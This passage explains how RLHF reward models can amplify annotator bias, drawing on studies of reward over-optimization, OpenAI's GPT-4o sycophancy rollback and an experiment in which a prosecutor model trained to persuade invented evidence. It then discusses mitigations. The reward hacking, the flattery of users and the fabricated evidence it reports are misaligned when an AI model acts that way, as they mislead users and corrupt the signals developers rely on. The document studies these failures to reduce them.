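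Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests. When half the labels had been swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers no higher than random ones. The damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

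### Reward over-optimization

Even with good labels, a reward model is an imperfect copy of its annotators' judgments. Over-optimization occurs when further training against a reward model raises its score but lowers the quality it is supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against those. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

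For the method of choosing the best of several answers, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (A − B × d)

Here d is the square root of the distance from the original model, and A and B are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at twice that value of d. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

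The formula with a and b cannot produce this fall if quality and persuasiveness are independent. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)*, a statistical review, makes the related point that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimization moves towards the answers it overrates.

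*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey, reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

More ratings help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compared reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the allowed distance from the original model or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. When the number of comparisons limits the gain, going from 10,000 to 100 million would raise it by only about 41%.

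These experiments leave out the errors that annotators share. They treat the gold model's score as the truth, so a bad answer that it scored highly would count as good. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and note that people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Over-optimization therefore adds to any bias in the ratings themselves, and a reward model that copied biased annotators perfectly would still reproduce their bias.

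### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has described a case that fits this account. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal may have raised b relative to a in the formula, without any user becoming more susceptible to flattery.

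OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Asking more users whether they liked the update would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

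Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that these users will favour agreement more than independent annotators do, because they often believe the mistake in their question, but they have not tested this. The OpenAI case is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish the effect of each change. Users noticed the flattery within days, but a persuasive factual error might go unnoticed for much longer.

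### Training a model to persuade

In the confident-tone example, persuasion is a by-product of training for approval. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model specifically to persuade. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and gave a probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far this probability rose.

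The smaller of two prosecutor models raised a stubborn juror's probability, which began at 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after it. After training, the model also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. Nobody had told it to do this, and the behavior carried over to conversations about house viewings and nutrition.

Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also linked to larger changes in the juror's belief. But the reward did not distinguish them from misleading tactics, which were among those most strongly linked to success. The models did not always invent claims deliberately. As training went on, they became worse at recognizing when their own claims had no basis in the evidence.

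The prosecutor used false information in nearly all trials after training against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. Resistance may therefore not protect people, because training against a resistant evaluator may put more pressure on a model to find tactics that work. But the juror was a language model, and people might have noticed the false information or stopped trusting the prosecutor.

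*Moloch's Bargain (2025)* found a similar pattern, also with simulated audiences. When models were trained to win sales, votes and attention on social media, better performance came with more harmful behaviour. Effects on real people may be much smaller, like the 2.3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues gained with their reward model for persuasion. But they used it only to select among replies, so their result doesn't show how large the effect of training against such a reward could be.

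### Limits on drift

The most direct way to limit amplification is to keep β low. At β = 1, a 55% preference for confident answers hardly changes how often the model sounds confident. But a lower β also reduces the gains in quality. In the formula with a and b, halving β halves the gains in both quality and persuasiveness, so their ratio stays the same. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping training early. It limited the damage from over-optimization but gave no better quality at a given distance from the original model.

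Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the drift limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by the same amount. Their rule deals with a reward model's errors in copying its annotators, so if all the annotators lean the same way, it will allow more drift in that direction as the number of comparisons grows.

Too much caution about errors in the reward model can also limit quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* reports that a standard method for guarding against these errors reached a lower peak in true quality than ordinary training.

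Short trials may not show a developer where to set the limit. Wang and colleagues compared six altered reward models by how far their scores exceeded the verdicts of stronger AI judges. They correctly forecast the ranking for training steps 20 to 30, but by step 200 it had largely reversed. The order held when they replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, so the reversal may mainly affect certain kinds of change.

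### Penalties for agreement and deception

A developer can also subtract the bias from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was originally:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

The weight of an answer is again exp(β × reward), and the penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the confident-tone example at β = 10, the formula gives (1/10) × log(7.39), or 0.2, which is the reward that annotators' bias had added. Of all the ways to prevent an increase in sycophancy, this penalty changes the trained model least, but it does not remove sycophancy that the original model already had.

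The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Such agreement is hard to detect when an answer only implies it or conveys it by leaving something out, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Persuasion is probably harder to penalize than agreement, because a penalty on confident, detailed and convincing answers would punish good explanations along with misleading ones.

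Wei and colleagues tested penalties for 11 misleading or coercive tactics, which another language model detected. After 200 training steps, the prosecutors used about 55% fewer of these tactics, but their effect on the juror grew by only about a quarter. First training the models on honest examples from a stronger model gave a better balance. Models taught to recognize invented evidence became almost perfect at spotting it but used about as many of the tactics as before.

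### Checkable rewards and fresh ratings

Tests and proof checkers avoid the problem where they apply, because a wrong proof gets no reward, however persuasive it is. For other tasks, partial checks could still help. If checking sources raised a from 0.1 to 0.5 while b stayed at 0.2, quality would improve two and a half times as much as persuasiveness, instead of half as much. But the checks must be good, because the simple automatic check in Wen and colleagues' programming task led to programs that were more convincing but hardly more correct.

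Developers can also collect new ratings as the model changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over four rounds, each time gathering comparisons of the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model and training the language model again. Over-optimization tended to decrease with each round, especially when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

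New ratings correct a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but not a preference that the annotators really have. If annotators still favour confident answers by 55% to 45%, the reward model will learn the same preference from each new round of ratings. Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, so their experiment did not test for biases that human annotators share.

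The bias could grow over repeated rounds of training. If each round starts from the latest model and measures drift from it, each round multiplies the odds of a confident answer again, as long as the ratings still compare confident answers with cautious ones. Ten rounds at β = 1 would then have the same effect as one round at β = 10, raising the share of confident answers from 20% to 65%. Starting each round from the original model prevents this build-up. Wolf and colleagues found that approach reliable, though it left less room for improvement. Either way, removing the bias requires annotators who do not share it, perhaps because they know the subject or have time to check the answers.
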